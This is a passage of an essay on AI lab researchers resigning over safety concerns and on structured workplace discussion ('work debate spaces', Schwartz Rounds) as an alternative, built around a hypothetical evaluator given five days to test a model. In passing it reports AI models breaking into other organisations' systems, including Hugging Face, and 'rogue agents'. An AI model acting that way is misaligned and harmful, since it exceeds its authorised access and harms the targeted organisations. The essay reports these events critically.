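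The list leaves out Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* reports that she announced her resignation in a *New York Times* essay. The list includes Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* gives his account of what he did before he resigned. The table compares Hitzig and Coxon with three others.

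| Who left | Stated conflict | Attempt to raise it inside | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | He no longer trusted the leadership to act responsibly as it approached human-level AI | By his account, he urged Sam Altman in 2023 to put more effort into safety, and little changed | He refused the exit agreement, and now runs a research group that forecasts AI's future |
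| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had come second to eye-catching products | He said he had long disagreed with the leadership about its priorities | OpenAI broke up the team he had led, and he joined Anthropic |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | The world faced several connected crises, and people found it hard to act on their values | None reported | He planned to write and to study poetry |
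| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT could exploit what users confide to it | None reported | Altman had said the week before that the advertising would continue |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic were racing towards AI that nobody could control | He told his bosses, and considered moving to safety work | Two colleagues agreed in public, and he testified to New York City Council |

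Leike's case is the closest to moral distress as Jameton defined it. He had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which researched how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. He judged that this research needed priority, and he wrote that his team had struggled to get the computing power for it. His account includes both a judgement and a constraint on acting on it, and he had argued with the leadership before he left.

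Hitzig also objected to something her company was actually doing. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs about God, and she feared advertisers could use this material to manipulate them in ways nobody could yet understand or prevent. She wrote that OpenAI "seems to have stopped asking the questions I'd joined to help answer". Because her concern was the manipulation of users, we can't tell from her case how the company treats warnings about catastrophe.

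Sharma had led Anthropic's research on safeguards, and his resignation letter contains little to support the headlines that presented his departure as a safety warning. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes him as writing that people there "constantly" faced pressure "to set aside what matters most". But he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society, and he gave no example of a decision that Anthropic had got wrong. He was also proud of his work there. He may have had a particular conflict in mind and chosen not to describe it, but readers can't count his letter as evidence of one.

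Coxon was much more specific about the danger, though he didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking its own rules. He had moved there from OpenAI in May because he thought Anthropic was more open about safety. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, he raised his worries with his bosses and considered changing jobs within the company. He decided against it because, he said, "Even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race."

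In his announcement on 8 September, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. But he then told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, and that he didn't think it was currently cutting corners (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). The statements are consistent if he thinks a responsible company would not join the race at all. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he was worried about the future, because a company under pressure to race eventually has to skip steps.

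Coxon therefore doesn't fit Jameton's original definition very well. No manager had stopped him from doing a particular thing, and his employer couldn't have given him what he wanted by changing one decision. Jameton's later definition, which covers judgements about a society's practices, suits him better. Kokotajlo, too, left over what he expected his company to do. An evaluator who leaves over a launch she has just watched can better explain what went wrong, but a person who waits for that kind of proof may leave too late to prevent anything.

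Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic agreed with much of what Coxon had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. He thought the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

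Fear of the technology evidently doesn't decide who leaves. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) points out that Coxon and Hubinger largely agree about the risk but disagree about whether the competition between companies justifies working for one. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate of something with no precedent, and many researchers would put it far lower. Colleagues who think the risk is negligible have no reason to leave over it, and wouldn't appear in a list of people who stayed despite their fears.

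### Other motives and quiet departures

A resignation can have several causes, and the person resigning has reason to mention the most respectable one. Someone may leave because she is tired, because a rival has offered her a better job, or because her shares have made her rich enough to stop working. She can have any of these motives and still be sincerely concerned about safety. Leike could have both thought that OpenAI neglected safety and wanted to work at Anthropic, where he expected to do the same research under better conditions.

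Money seems an unlikely motive for Coxon. He told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he was also criticising. Axios notes that people who resigned earlier had usually worked for years and presumably kept their shares. Giving up money is good evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't make a forecast more accurate.

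Some people leave without giving a reason that anyone can check. Mira Murati, then a senior executive at OpenAI, said in September 2024 that she wanted time for her own exploration. Later reports linked her departure to tension over the speed of development, while OpenAI called it a personal decision. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, left in the same week as Leike but didn't attribute his decision to safety. El Observador rightly doesn't count either Murati or Sutskever among the twelve.

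Many other departures must have gone unreported. A junior engineer may say nothing because they need a reference or a visa, or think nobody would be interested. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit terms also gave people a financial reason to keep quiet. Others stay at the company but move to another team to avoid the work that troubles them, as Coxon considered doing. The people who announce that they left over safety are probably unusually confident, well off or angry, and a poor guide to those who leave quietly.

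Dismissals differ from resignations because the employee didn't choose to leave. In *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, Dugan cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. When a council member asked about the firings, OpenAI's representative said she didn't know whether that was the reason and that the company protected employees who reported safety concerns. Colleagues who see such a dismissal may decide to leave before it happens to them.

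### George the chemist

Many people who stay argue that somebody worse would replace them. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave an example of this argument in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973, with J. J. C. Smart). In his example, George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George strongly opposes. The older chemist replies that the research will continue with or without him, and that the next candidate has no scruples and would probably pursue it with more zeal.

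A utilitarian, who judges actions by their total consequences, would readily say that George should accept, because his family gets an income and the weapons arrive more slowly. Williams objected that this reasoning treats George's opposition to such weapons as one more preference to add to the sum, when it is among the commitments that make his life his own. He also objected that it makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself.

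A critic can object that George is protecting his conscience at the expense of the people those weapons might kill. Williams replied in a later essay that a person who refuses to make weapons is usually thinking about the weapons and their victims, and that the charge of self-indulgence fits only someone who is admiring his own purity. This fairly defends George's motives, but his refusal doesn't help the victims if the zealous chemist gets the job.

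The older chemist's prediction that someone less scrupulous would take George's place also needs checking. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* calls Coxon "one of hundreds just like him" in Silicon Valley, so Anthropic could presumably replace him easily. His departure neither slowed its research much nor made it much more dangerous. When Leike left OpenAI, however, the company dissolved his team and spread its work among other groups rather than appointing a less scrupulous leader, a possibility the older chemist never mentions.

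The evaluator can roughly estimate how much difference her staying makes. Suppose she works on four launches a year and persuades the company to fix something important in one launch out of ten. If her replacement would manage this in one launch out of twenty, her staying improves 4 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 0.2 launches a year, or one every five years. If the replacement would do as well as she does, her staying makes no difference, however good her work is. She can only guess at both success rates, and her salary gives her a reason to overestimate the gap between them.

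George can reduce the danger by working slowly, because the danger comes from what his laboratory makes, but the evaluator has to work well to do any good. If she stays but is too tired or cynical to look hard for a model's dangerous abilities, she may be worse than the person who would have replaced her.

AI companies use the same argument about one another. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but believed no rival would be as responsible, so they had to get there first. Marks likewise gave fear of "less responsible" competitors as one reason companies keep building, along with commercial pressure. The companies can't all be more responsible than the others, so some must be wrong. But one may be right, and its employees can't dismiss the argument just because less careful people also find it convenient.

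### Influence and complicity

The best argument for staying is that insiders can change decisions outsiders never hear about. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. They could do so because they still worked there and had seen how the model behaved. Insiders also do the safety work itself, and a better test or filter protects people even if the person who built it loses every argument about launch dates.

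Coxon replies that such work helps the company keep racing. In his resignation posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, he argued that anyone who enters the race to solve alignment needs extraordinary confidence that there is no better course. Good safety staff can also make a company more attractive to customers, regulators and cautious recruits. The evaluator's signature helps the company in a similar but smaller way, because the executives can point to her report when someone asks whether they tested the model.

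People who defend staying can accept that safety staff contribute to the race and still deny that this makes their work wrong. A doctor who treats soldiers helps an army keep fighting, but few people would tell her to leave the wounded untreated. The judgment depends on whether the work prevents more harm than it enables, and whether leaving could realistically stop the race. A few resignations have not stopped it so far. A large, coordinated departure might, but a person deciding alone would have to know that others would follow.

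Hirschman saw another danger in staying. Drawing on the former official James Thomson, he described how doubters in President Lyndon Johnson's administration kept their posts during the Vietnam War. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official dissenters. This eased the doubters' consciences and let their colleagues feel open-minded, but it also made the doubters' objections predictable and easy to discount. An evaluator who objects before every launch but still signs every report could end up in the same role.

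An employee has more influence if her manager believes she might leave. But the threat works only if he needs her, and she can't repeat it every few months. It can also strain a relationship based on trust. Someone who has spent years patiently explaining risks may persuade an executive who would resent an ultimatum. Turner considered Jeff Dean the one person whose threat to leave Google could matter, which suggests that few employees have this power.

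Leaving may not end the distress either. The engineer in Widder and colleagues' study who had left several jobs over ethical concerns was still cynical in the next one. Someone who worries about catastrophic risk also knows that the company she left can still cause a catastrophe, and she now learns about its plans from the news. Leaving is more likely to relieve guilt about taking part than fear of what the company will do, so it could help considerably if her distress came mainly from taking part.

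### What a resignation tells outsiders

Coxon's resignation is the best example of a public warning that people noticed. His posts were viewed more than 150 million times within two days, according to Fortune (2026). Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and within days the heads of rival companies said it was time to slow down.

In October, Coxon testified to New York City Council, which was considering several AI bills. One would give whistleblowers part of the fines that authorities recover from AI companies, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Kokotajlo and Turner testified remotely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent representatives after the council's speaker warned that she might subpoena them. The representatives had to answer former employees' criticisms in public, which few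 current employees could have arranged.

It's much less certain that the resignation caused the companies to change course. Both had already paused some of their work after their models broke into other organisations' systems. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. The *Wall Street Journal*'s account, carried by Hindustan Times, compares his warning to a match dropped on a pile of worrying developments, which seems about right.

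Earlier resigners had said similar things to much smaller audiences. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asks why Coxon's warning spread when so many others had not. The break-ins had made the danger easier to imagine, and current colleagues confirmed what Coxon said, but he controlled neither. Someone who resigns now hoping for the same reaction will probably be disappointed, because each new warning is less surprising than the last.

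A public resignation can also confuse people. Fortune complained that Coxon's announcement left readers frightened and unsure what to do. He made proposals in interviews, starting with an agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict AI systems' work on improving themselves, but far fewer people will have read those. Some supporters of faster development saw his exit as part of a coordinated plot to bring in rules that favour the largest companies. He says he decided alone, then asked friends and AI safety advocates for advice, and that the advocates then helped spread his message.

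Hubinger and Marks showed that people can warn the public without resigning. Their statements may carry more weight with some listeners, since nobody could dismiss them as bitter former employees. But they spoke in response to Coxon, at a company whose chief executive largely agreed with him. An evaluator whose executives deny any danger couldn't count on the same tolerance.

### Who remains

Hirschman's railway customers suggest that a company may lose dissent when its cautious employees leave. The threshold model, in which each person objects only after a certain number of others have, shows how this could happen. If ten engineers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the first objects to a launch unprompted and the others join her one by one. But if she quietly resigned the week before, the lowest remaining threshold is 1, so none of the remaining nine objects.

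If she resigns publicly, the result could be the opposite. Her colleagues may count her resignation as the first objection, which is enough for the engineer with a threshold of 1 to object, and then the rest in turn. Coxon seems to have hoped for something like this. He asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because the technology was coming anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions, rather than simply telling them to quit. He also claimed that many executives and senior researchers toned down their private fears when they spoke to the press.

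The model can't show which effect is larger in practice, and it leaves out what engineers do after they leave. Some move to companies they consider more careful, which may make the careless company worse and the careful one better. The overall effect is uncertain. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI partly over safety and built a company that Coxon considers the more responsible of the two. But they also created one of OpenAI's strongest competitors, which added to the race that Coxon left.

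Coxon said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". If so, the departures of 2021 and 2024 may partly explain it, because many of the people who had thought hardest about those stakes left. But they may have left because they were already losing disputes over safety. If they had stayed, they might only have become official dissenters.

The evaluator could avoid some of this guesswork by deciding before the next launch what would make her leave. She might stay through one more shortened test but go if someone removes the list of missing tests from her report. A limit set early is harder to abandon later, and telling her manager about it gives him a chance to respond. She would do better to discuss the limit with colleagues who know the work, since they may have seen something she missed or be thinking of leaving themselves.

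## How does a collective space for discussing work function?

A work debate space is a regular, organised discussion in which people examine how they really do their work and what stops them from doing it well. It is meant to connect them with people who can make decisions about the problems they raise. The evaluator lacks that connection when she talks privately with colleagues about what would make her leave. They know the work and give her advice, but none of them can change the next testing schedule. The idea of a work debate space comes from French research on work, and the most detailed account of one in practice is about electricians.

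### Prescribed and real work

Early in the twentieth century, the American engineer Frederick Taylor wanted managers to plan every job and workers to carry it out exactly as planned. French researchers, many of them at the Conservatoire national des arts et métiers in Paris, later watched people at work and found that they could rarely follow the plan exactly. Prescribed work is what an organisation asks for in its procedures, schedules and targets, while real work is what people do to get the job finished. Kawasaki and Mascia (2025), in *Discussing the challenges of Operational Experience Feedback processes*, explain that the two differ because no instruction can anticipate every situation, so people have to adjust.

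The evaluator's instructions might be to run a set of biology tasks and report the score. In practice, the software that connects the model to its tools crashes twice, she has to guess whether the model can't do a task or is refusing to, and she drops two tasks to finish by Friday. Unless she tells the executives about these adjustments, they will see the score and assume she ran the tests as instructed.

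People often have good reason to hide their adjustments. If an electrician breaks a safety rule to restore someone's power and nothing goes wrong, his managers seldom find out. If an accident happens, they discover the broken rule and question his competence.

### Dejours, Clot and Detchessahar

In the 1970s the psychiatrist Christophe Dejours began studying how people stay sane in jobs that frighten them or wear them down. He uses the term "ethical suffering" for what people feel when their work makes them take part in acts they morally condemn. This overlaps with moral distress, but Jameton used that term for nurses who couldn't do what they thought was right. An evaluator who signs a report she expects will mislead people may feel both.

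Dejours also argued that groups build defences against such feelings. His best-known example is building workers who mock fear, take needless risks and expect newcomers to join in. He thought a man who admitted fearing the scaffolding would remind the others of a danger they had to forget in order to climb it. The defence lets them work but makes the danger very hard to discuss. A team of evaluators could build a similar defence from running jokes about the end of the world, so that anyone who raised the subject seriously would spoil the mood. The theory is hard to test, since a worker who says he isn't afraid can count as evidence for it.

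Kawasaki and Mascia apply Dejours's theory to companies' systems for reporting safety problems. They suggest that both managers and field workers may stay silent to protect themselves from questions about their competence. If so, inviting people to speak openly won't achieve much by itself, because a useful discussion has to include those questions.

The psychologist Yves Clot focuses more on work than on suffering. He argues that people suffer when they can't do work they would be proud of, and that what they had to leave undone continues to trouble them. He wants colleagues to argue about what good work is. In one of his methods, a researcher films two people who do the same job. Each comments on their own film, and then they discuss both films together. Two evaluators might find that one stops a test as soon as the model refuses, while the other rephrases the request six times. They would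 then have to argue about when a test is finished. Because this is a question about the quality of the work, they need not accuse each other of being lazy or obsessive.

The management researcher Mathieu Detchessahar considers organising such discussion part of a manager's job. According to *A democratisation of work*, he attributes damage to employees' health to whatever prevents managers from regulating the work, while Clot attributes it to whatever prevents employees from doing the work well. Managers who spend all day reporting to their own superiors have no time to help their teams with conflicting demands, so Detchessahar wants them to have fewer distractions and regular discussions with their staff.

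Researchers disagree about whether managers should attend these discussions. The ergonomist Raoni Rocha (2023), in *O debate nas Ciências do Trabalho*, explains that Dejours and Clot prefer to bring together only the people whose work is under discussion, so that they can speak freely. Both aim first to change how people understand and experience their work, and expect practical changes to follow indirectly. Dejours also values informal conversation, which builds trust. Rocha, following Detchessahar, wants formal meetings that managers may attend, because somebody has to act on what people say. All agree that nobody should be punished for speaking.

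Rocha concludes that his own field, ergonomics, has thought hardest about turning discussion into lasting change. He isn't neutral, since one of the methods he compares is his own. But the evaluator would need some of what each side offers, because she may speak more freely without her manager, yet her team needs him to get anything to the executives.

### The electricity company

Rocha developed his method over three years at two companies in western France, one distributing electricity and the other gas. In his doctoral thesis, *Du silence organisationnel au développement du débat structuré sur le travail*, Rocha (2014) describes both as places of organisational silence, with many rules and strict penalties for breaking them. At the electricity site that became his pilot, each technician had reported about two dangerous situations a year. Technicians at one of the gas sites told him they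 reported so little because nobody seemed to follow up their reports, and because they feared that describing a near-accident would make people doubt their professionalism. They talked about such things in the corridor or at the coffee machine instead.

Rocha and his supervisors, François Daniellou and Vanina Mollo, first observed the work and interviewed managers. They then set up discussion groups at four sites, two in each company. The pilot group had one supervisor and five or six technicians who worked on customers' electrical connections. Rocha and the company's accident-prevention expert led the first sessions, which lasted an hour and a half and took place about every two weeks. The thesis reports four of these sessions, but *O retorno de experiência e o lugar dos espaços de discussão sobre o trabalho* (Rocha, Daniellou and Mollo, 2014) reports six over three months.

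The group began with dangerous situations already in the company's database, and then designed a routine that it could keep up without the researchers:

1. Technicians photograph anything significant they come across, including faults and their own ways of getting round a problem.
2. They give the photographs to the supervisor when they report to him at the end of the day.
3. The supervisor chooses some for the weekly meeting on Tuesday morning, where he sets aside about twenty minutes. The technician who took the picture explains it, and the group discusses how dangerous the situation is and what to do.
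4. The supervisor writes down what the group decides. At the next meeting he tells the technicians what management has and hasn't done about it.

The supervisor preferred cases that came up often or would teach the younger technicians something. He also deliberately chose photographs from people who seldom brought any.

One picture showed an electrical panel, still live, that builders had taken off a wall and left on a chair. The technician who found it said there was nothing he could have done, and doubted that it was very dangerous. A second technician said that a visiting child might reach behind it. A third admitted that after you see enough cases like this, they start to seem normal. The supervisor thought they couldn't leave it as it was, and suggested having the cable disconnected. The first technician conceded that the second might have a point. The group decided to call the network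 team, warn the customer, and keep insulating tape and warning stickers in every van.

Rocha and colleagues present this as views converging through discussion, but the first technician gave way only after his supervisor had taken the other side, so he may have been deferring to his boss. Dejours and Clot leave managers out to avoid this risk.

Once the routine was running, each technician brought in something roughly every two weeks, up from two reports a year. The figures aren't quite comparable, because the photographs also covered clever improvisations and minor hazards. One technician wanted to warn the others about autumn leaves after he stepped out of his van into half a metre of them and nearly twisted his ankle. Supervisors cared more about rare, serious dangers, but technicians also wanted to discuss the small ones they met every day.

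At the second electricity site, technicians were in conflict with the office that sent them urgent jobs, and they refused some of those jobs. Six technicians spent half a day in the office, and four of its staff spent half a day with the technicians. The two groups then agreed that the office would send most jobs from ten o'clock instead of eight, which gave technicians time to see how their day was going. The office would also phone twice a day to check on progress.

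At the second gas site, technicians regularly worked on installations that contractors had not built to the safety rules. They agreed that this could be dangerous, but refusing meant extra travel and rescheduling, and they believed a good technician managed whatever the conditions. They also thought that if one of them refused a job, a colleague would probably accept it, and they feared that the company would give refused work to the contractors. The group proposed discussing these cases every morning until it had common criteria for refusal. Such criteria would also help an evaluator who expects a colleague to sign if she won't, because the colleague would be applying the same criteria.

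The gas company did not continue the routines its groups had designed, and the researchers followed only the pilot group in detail. They chose it partly because it was small and had kept up its meetings more regularly than the other electricity site. Rocha had also helped create the meetings whose effects he assessed. The study therefore shows how a debate space can work under good conditions, but it is a poor guide to how often such spaces will work.

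Rocha argues that the discussion has to be regular, deal with real work and look for solutions, and that the immediate supervisor has to lead it and protect the time for it. He also thinks participants need to trust one another and help design the format. Senior managers must be committed and aware of their organisation's weaknesses, and named people must be responsible for keeping the project going. The group must also be able to settle some questions itself and pass the rest on.

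Punishment was a harder problem. The electricity company eventually listed reporting significant events among its six most important safety rules, and its managers promised not to punish people for reporting. But they could still punish a deliberate breach of the rules if an analysis of the circumstances justified it. A technician whose photograph revealed his own shortcut therefore had to trust the managers to judge him fairly.

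### Subsidiarity

The pilot group soon ran into problems it had no power to solve. Rocha dealt with them by applying subsidiarity, the principle that an organisation should settle each question at the lowest level able to do so. The idea is old in political philosophy. *Possibilités, conditions et limites d'un management subsidiaire*, a study of discussion spaces in a French regional bank, describes the aim of subsidiarity as keeping decisions as close as possible to the action.

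In Rocha's version of subsidiarity, a higher level may not take over a question that a lower level can handle, but it must deal with any question that the lower level can't. The second duty keeps subsidiarity from becoming an excuse to leave people alone with their problems. Rattay and colleagues observed city employees whose workshops made them feel responsible for their projects, but nobody above them had a duty to answer their questions.

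In the pilot group, for example, technicians carried their tool bags up ladders, and the company's latest model was so shallow and floppy that tools could fall out onto people below. Several technicians had noticed this separately. Some used a bucket instead, and others had tied two bags together with copper wire or stiffened them with plastic rods. When the problem came up at a meeting, the site manager had rods fitted to all the bags, which was the most the site could do.

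The site couldn't change the company's standard equipment, so the question went to the prevention unit and the regional management committee, and then to the national specialists in working at height. The specialists brought in a supplier, who met the technicians to discuss a better design. The prototype was lighter and more rigid, with magnetic flaps. Once the group had approved it, the company told its other sites about it.

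Rocha adds that a higher level should ask what would allow the lower one to handle the next such case itself. For example, cars and lorries often knocked over roadside electricity boxes, and technicians kept repairing them. The management committee approved a standard procedure for putting metal guards around the boxes, and the sites could then install the guards on their own. Rocha wanted fewer questions to be passed up, because senior managers who receive every problem will soon be unable to deal with any.

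Both examples are easy in one respect, because nobody at the company wanted tools to fall on people. One manager said the guards probably also saved money, although nobody calculated how much. A question about delaying a product launch would create conflict between the people who ask it and the executives who have to answer. Subsidiarity would require the executives to answer the question, but they could still disagree with the people who raised it.

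### Twenty meetings and no discussion

A company can hold many meetings without having a debate space. Detchessahar, Gentil and colleagues (2018) studied a high-risk industrial plant with nearly 1,400 employees, where production units stopped every year for maintenance that regularly overran. For *Between noise and silence, engineering a dialog about work*, they interviewed 33 people, followed twelve through their work and observed twelve types of meeting.

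The plant had at least twenty scheduled daily or weekly meetings to coordinate maintenance, yet managers called the work itself a "black box". At nine each morning, about twenty people met to go through the day's priorities. A notice on the wall reminded them not to complain about matters that weren't on the agenda. The maintenance teams' representatives could speak only when questioned, and often didn't know the answer because they seldom visited the worksites. The team heads knew more, but meetings and phone calls left them little time to visit the sites either.

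The plant also required teams to send an alert whenever a delay of more than half an hour affected the plan. One manager admitted that people sent the alert after they had solved the problem, because otherwise the phone wouldn't stop ringing. Project managers who didn't trust the official information went to see for themselves, or called meetings directly with subcontractors. These meetings often produced good solutions, because the people who knew the work were talking to people who could decide. But the meetings left out the team heads, who were supposed to be in charge, and spread contradictory information.

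Detchessahar and colleagues identify four faults in the official meetings. The meetings dealt with the plan instead of the work, the people closest to the work weren't there, managers ran them in a way that discouraged discussion, and nothing connected them to meetings among the teams on site. The article doesn't report whether a new set of meetings worked better, so it is stronger evidence of what prevents discussion than of what produces it.

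A launch meeting at an AI company could have the same faults. The evaluator might sit through an hour of slides about dates and open tasks, and speak only to confirm that her tests will finish on Friday.

### The evaluator's five days in a debate space

Suppose the evaluator's team of six has a debate space. Her manager leads it for an hour every Tuesday, and the company has promised not to use anything said there against the speaker. On Monday, she learned that she would get five days instead of three weeks.

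**Describing the work.** She brings her test plan, as the electricians brought photographs. She shows the team what she would do in three weeks, what fits into five days and what she will have to leave out. She doesn't start by calling the launch reckless, because her colleagues would then have to defend or attack the company before they knew the facts. If another team has already spent a month testing an almost identical version, a colleague may know and say so, which would resolve much of the problem.

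**Comparing judgements.** The manager asks each person in turn for an opinion, so nobody has to wait for someone else to object first. Two colleagues think five days is enough for a model so similar to the last one. A third says he also dropped important tests before the previous launch and told nobody. The other two aren't sure.

At this step, private distress becomes a shared question. Before, the team could treat the matter as her quarrel with the schedule, or as a sign that she worries too much. Now that a colleague has recognised the same problem in his own work, they can ask what any evaluator should do when there isn't enough time. They don't have to agree on the answer, and she may be just as angry as before. Even if they agree, they may be wrong, because members of a group can reinforce one another's mistakes, as Kawasaki and Mascia note.

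Discussing work together can help colleagues separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. Suppose one colleague says that running each task once is enough, but the model can complete a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten. A single run will miss this ability 90 per cent of the time, while twenty independent runs will all miss it about 12 per cent of the time (0.9^20). If the colleague accepts this calculation, the group has settled a disagreement about facts.

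They still disagree about whether a 12 per cent chance of missing such an ability is acceptable, given that the model will have filters and many people would benefit from it. No further test will resolve this, because it is largely a question of values. Such a disagreement is seldom purely about values, though, since they may also disagree about how well the filters work, a factual question they can't answer by Friday.

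The manager controls the order of the tests, so the team can settle some matters itself. It agrees to skip some automated question sets that recent models all pass and use the time saved to run the six most informative tasks twenty times each. It also agrees to begin every report with a list of the tests it leaves out. If all six evaluators do this before every launch, the list no longer looks like one person's protest.

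The team can't move the launch or get early access to the final version of the model, so the manager takes a written question to the head of safety. The head of safety can arrange access but can't change the date, and passes that part on to the executives. The team asks for three days to repeat its main tests on the final version. If the answer is no, it wants to know who accepts the release without those tests, and on what grounds. The note records that two of the six consider the tests unnecessary, without naming them.

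**Receiving a reasoned answer.** On Thursday the executives offer two days with the final version and refuse any longer delay. They explain that the model differs little from the last one and that only a small group of customers will have it for the first month. They also promise to postpone the launch if any of the six tasks reveals a dangerous ability. The evaluator can check these reasons and challenge them at the next meeting, which she could not have done if the executives had replied only that they took safety very seriously.

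She may still think they are wrong, and so still be in moral distress by Jameton's definition. But she no longer has to guess whether they understood what her tests left out.

A month after the release, the team reviews the outcome by running the tests it had to skip. If it finds a dangerous ability, the company has to deal with a model that people are already using, and the team has strong evidence that it needs more time before the next launch. If it finds nothing after this launch or the next three, the evaluator has some reason to think that five days is closer to enough than she believed. The review also takes time, and a company that won't make time for it in a quiet month is unlikely to allow more time for testing before a launch.

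All this depends on a manager who sympathises with her. If he had cut the testing time himself, her colleagues might say much less in front of him. They could meet without him first, as Dejours and Clot recommend, but they would need someone else to raise the question with more senior managers.

### Other places to take the problem

The evaluator could raise the five days in several other settings, each of which has a different purpose.

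| Setting | What prompts it | What would probably happen |
|---|---|---|
| Project meeting | The launch schedule | She confirms that the tests will finish on Friday |
| Incident review | Harm, or a near miss | Nobody discusses the five days unless something goes wrong |
| Therapy | Her own suffering | She copes better, and the schedule stays the same |
| Complaint procedure | A suspected breach or a formal concern | An investigator confirms that the right people made the decision |
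| Work debate space | A regular date in the calendar | The team changes its tests and asks the executives for more time |

A project meeting has to keep to its agenda for the project to get finished. The plant's managers reasonably wanted a quick daily check on priorities, but they mistakenly expected to learn how the work was going from the same meeting.

Incident reviews are closer to debate spaces, and the electricians' routine began as an attempt to improve the company's reporting system. But reviewers usually look for the causes of a past event, and the people involved may give shallow or defensive accounts because they fear blame. Kawasaki and Mascia also describe a "deliberation gap", in which field workers report problems but have no part in deciding what to do about them. Companies with limited time tend to review the events that could have done the most harm, so they would rarely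 review a shortened test that nobody can link to any harm.

Therapy can help the evaluator sleep, or work out why this launch upsets her more than the last one did. But a therapist can't judge whether twenty runs are enough, and has to keep what she says confidential, so therapy can't bring her concerns to the executives. A debate space can't replace therapy if she is seriously depressed, and she shouldn't have to describe her symptoms to colleagues to discuss a test plan.

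A complaint procedure suits some problems better than a weekly meeting. If someone had forged her test results, raising it first at the meeting, in front of her manager and colleagues, could warn the person responsible.

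## Do such spaces help, and could they work in an AI company?

The evaluator's Tuesday meeting is hypothetical, and there seems to be no published trial of a work debate space at an AI company. The French electricians' meetings took place under unusually good conditions. Most of the other evidence comes from hospitals, which have tried several kinds of organised discussion. These discussions differ in whether anyone is supposed to act on what people say.

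| Practice | What happens | Route to decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Round | Staff tell a large audience how their work has affected them, and the audience responds | None, by design |
| Moral case deliberation | A facilitator leads a small group through a moral question from a real case | Only if the group can act on its own conclusions |
| Moral distress consultation | Trained consultants meet distressed staff to find out what causes the distress and what could change | The consultants can take the causes to managers |
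| Work debate space | A team examines how it really does its work | The manager passes on what the team can't settle |

### Schwartz Rounds

Schwartz Rounds began in Boston and reached Britain in 2009. A Round usually takes place once a month over a free lunch and lasts an hour. A few staff members describe how a case or a kind of work affected them, and two facilitators then lead a discussion among 30 to more than 100 people. Anyone who works for the organisation can come, and nobody has to speak. The group doesn't try to solve problems or draw up plans.

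The main evaluation in England is by Maben, Taylor and colleagues (2018), in *A realist informed mixed-methods evaluation of Schwartz Center Rounds® in England*. They held 177 interviews, watched 42 Rounds and surveyed staff at ten organisations. Dawson, McCarthy and colleagues (2021) report the survey in detail in *Effectiveness of a group intervention to reduce the psychological distress*. They compared 51 people who attended at least half of their organisation's Rounds over eight months with 233 who attended none, using a standard 12-item questionnaire to identify those distressed enough to benefit from professional help. The share of people this distressed fell from 25 to 12 per cent among regular attenders, but only from 37 to 34 per cent among those who attended none.

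Dawson and colleagues then adjusted for differences between the groups, such as occupation, seniority and initial distress, and obtained an odds ratio of 0.197. This means the odds of distress (the number of distressed people divided by the number who aren't) were about 80 per cent lower for regular attenders. The paper gives the reduction as 19.7 per cent, which is a misreading of the ratio. The sample was so small that the true reduction could plausibly be anything from 18 to 95 per cent. They had calculated that they needed 114 people in each group but had only 51 attenders, among whom a fall from 25 to 12 per cent amounts to about seven people.

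The survey found no effect on compassion, self-reflection or engagement with work. In interviews, staff said Rounds had increased their empathy and changed how they worked, but Maben and colleagues couldn't watch them at work afterwards to check. Maben had sat on the board of the foundation that supports Rounds in Britain, but stepped down when the evaluation started.

The questionnaire measured general distress, which can come from grief, overwork or trouble at home. A nurse could feel much better after a Round about a child's death and still be unable to stop a treatment she thinks is wrong.

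### How self-selection can flatter the results

Staff chose whether to attend. Those who came regularly were already less distressed and more engaged with their work before their first Round. Of these regular attenders, 23 per cent were in the most junior pay bands, compared with 49 per cent of those who never came. Statistical adjustment can account for measured differences like these, but not for what happens to people during the eight months.

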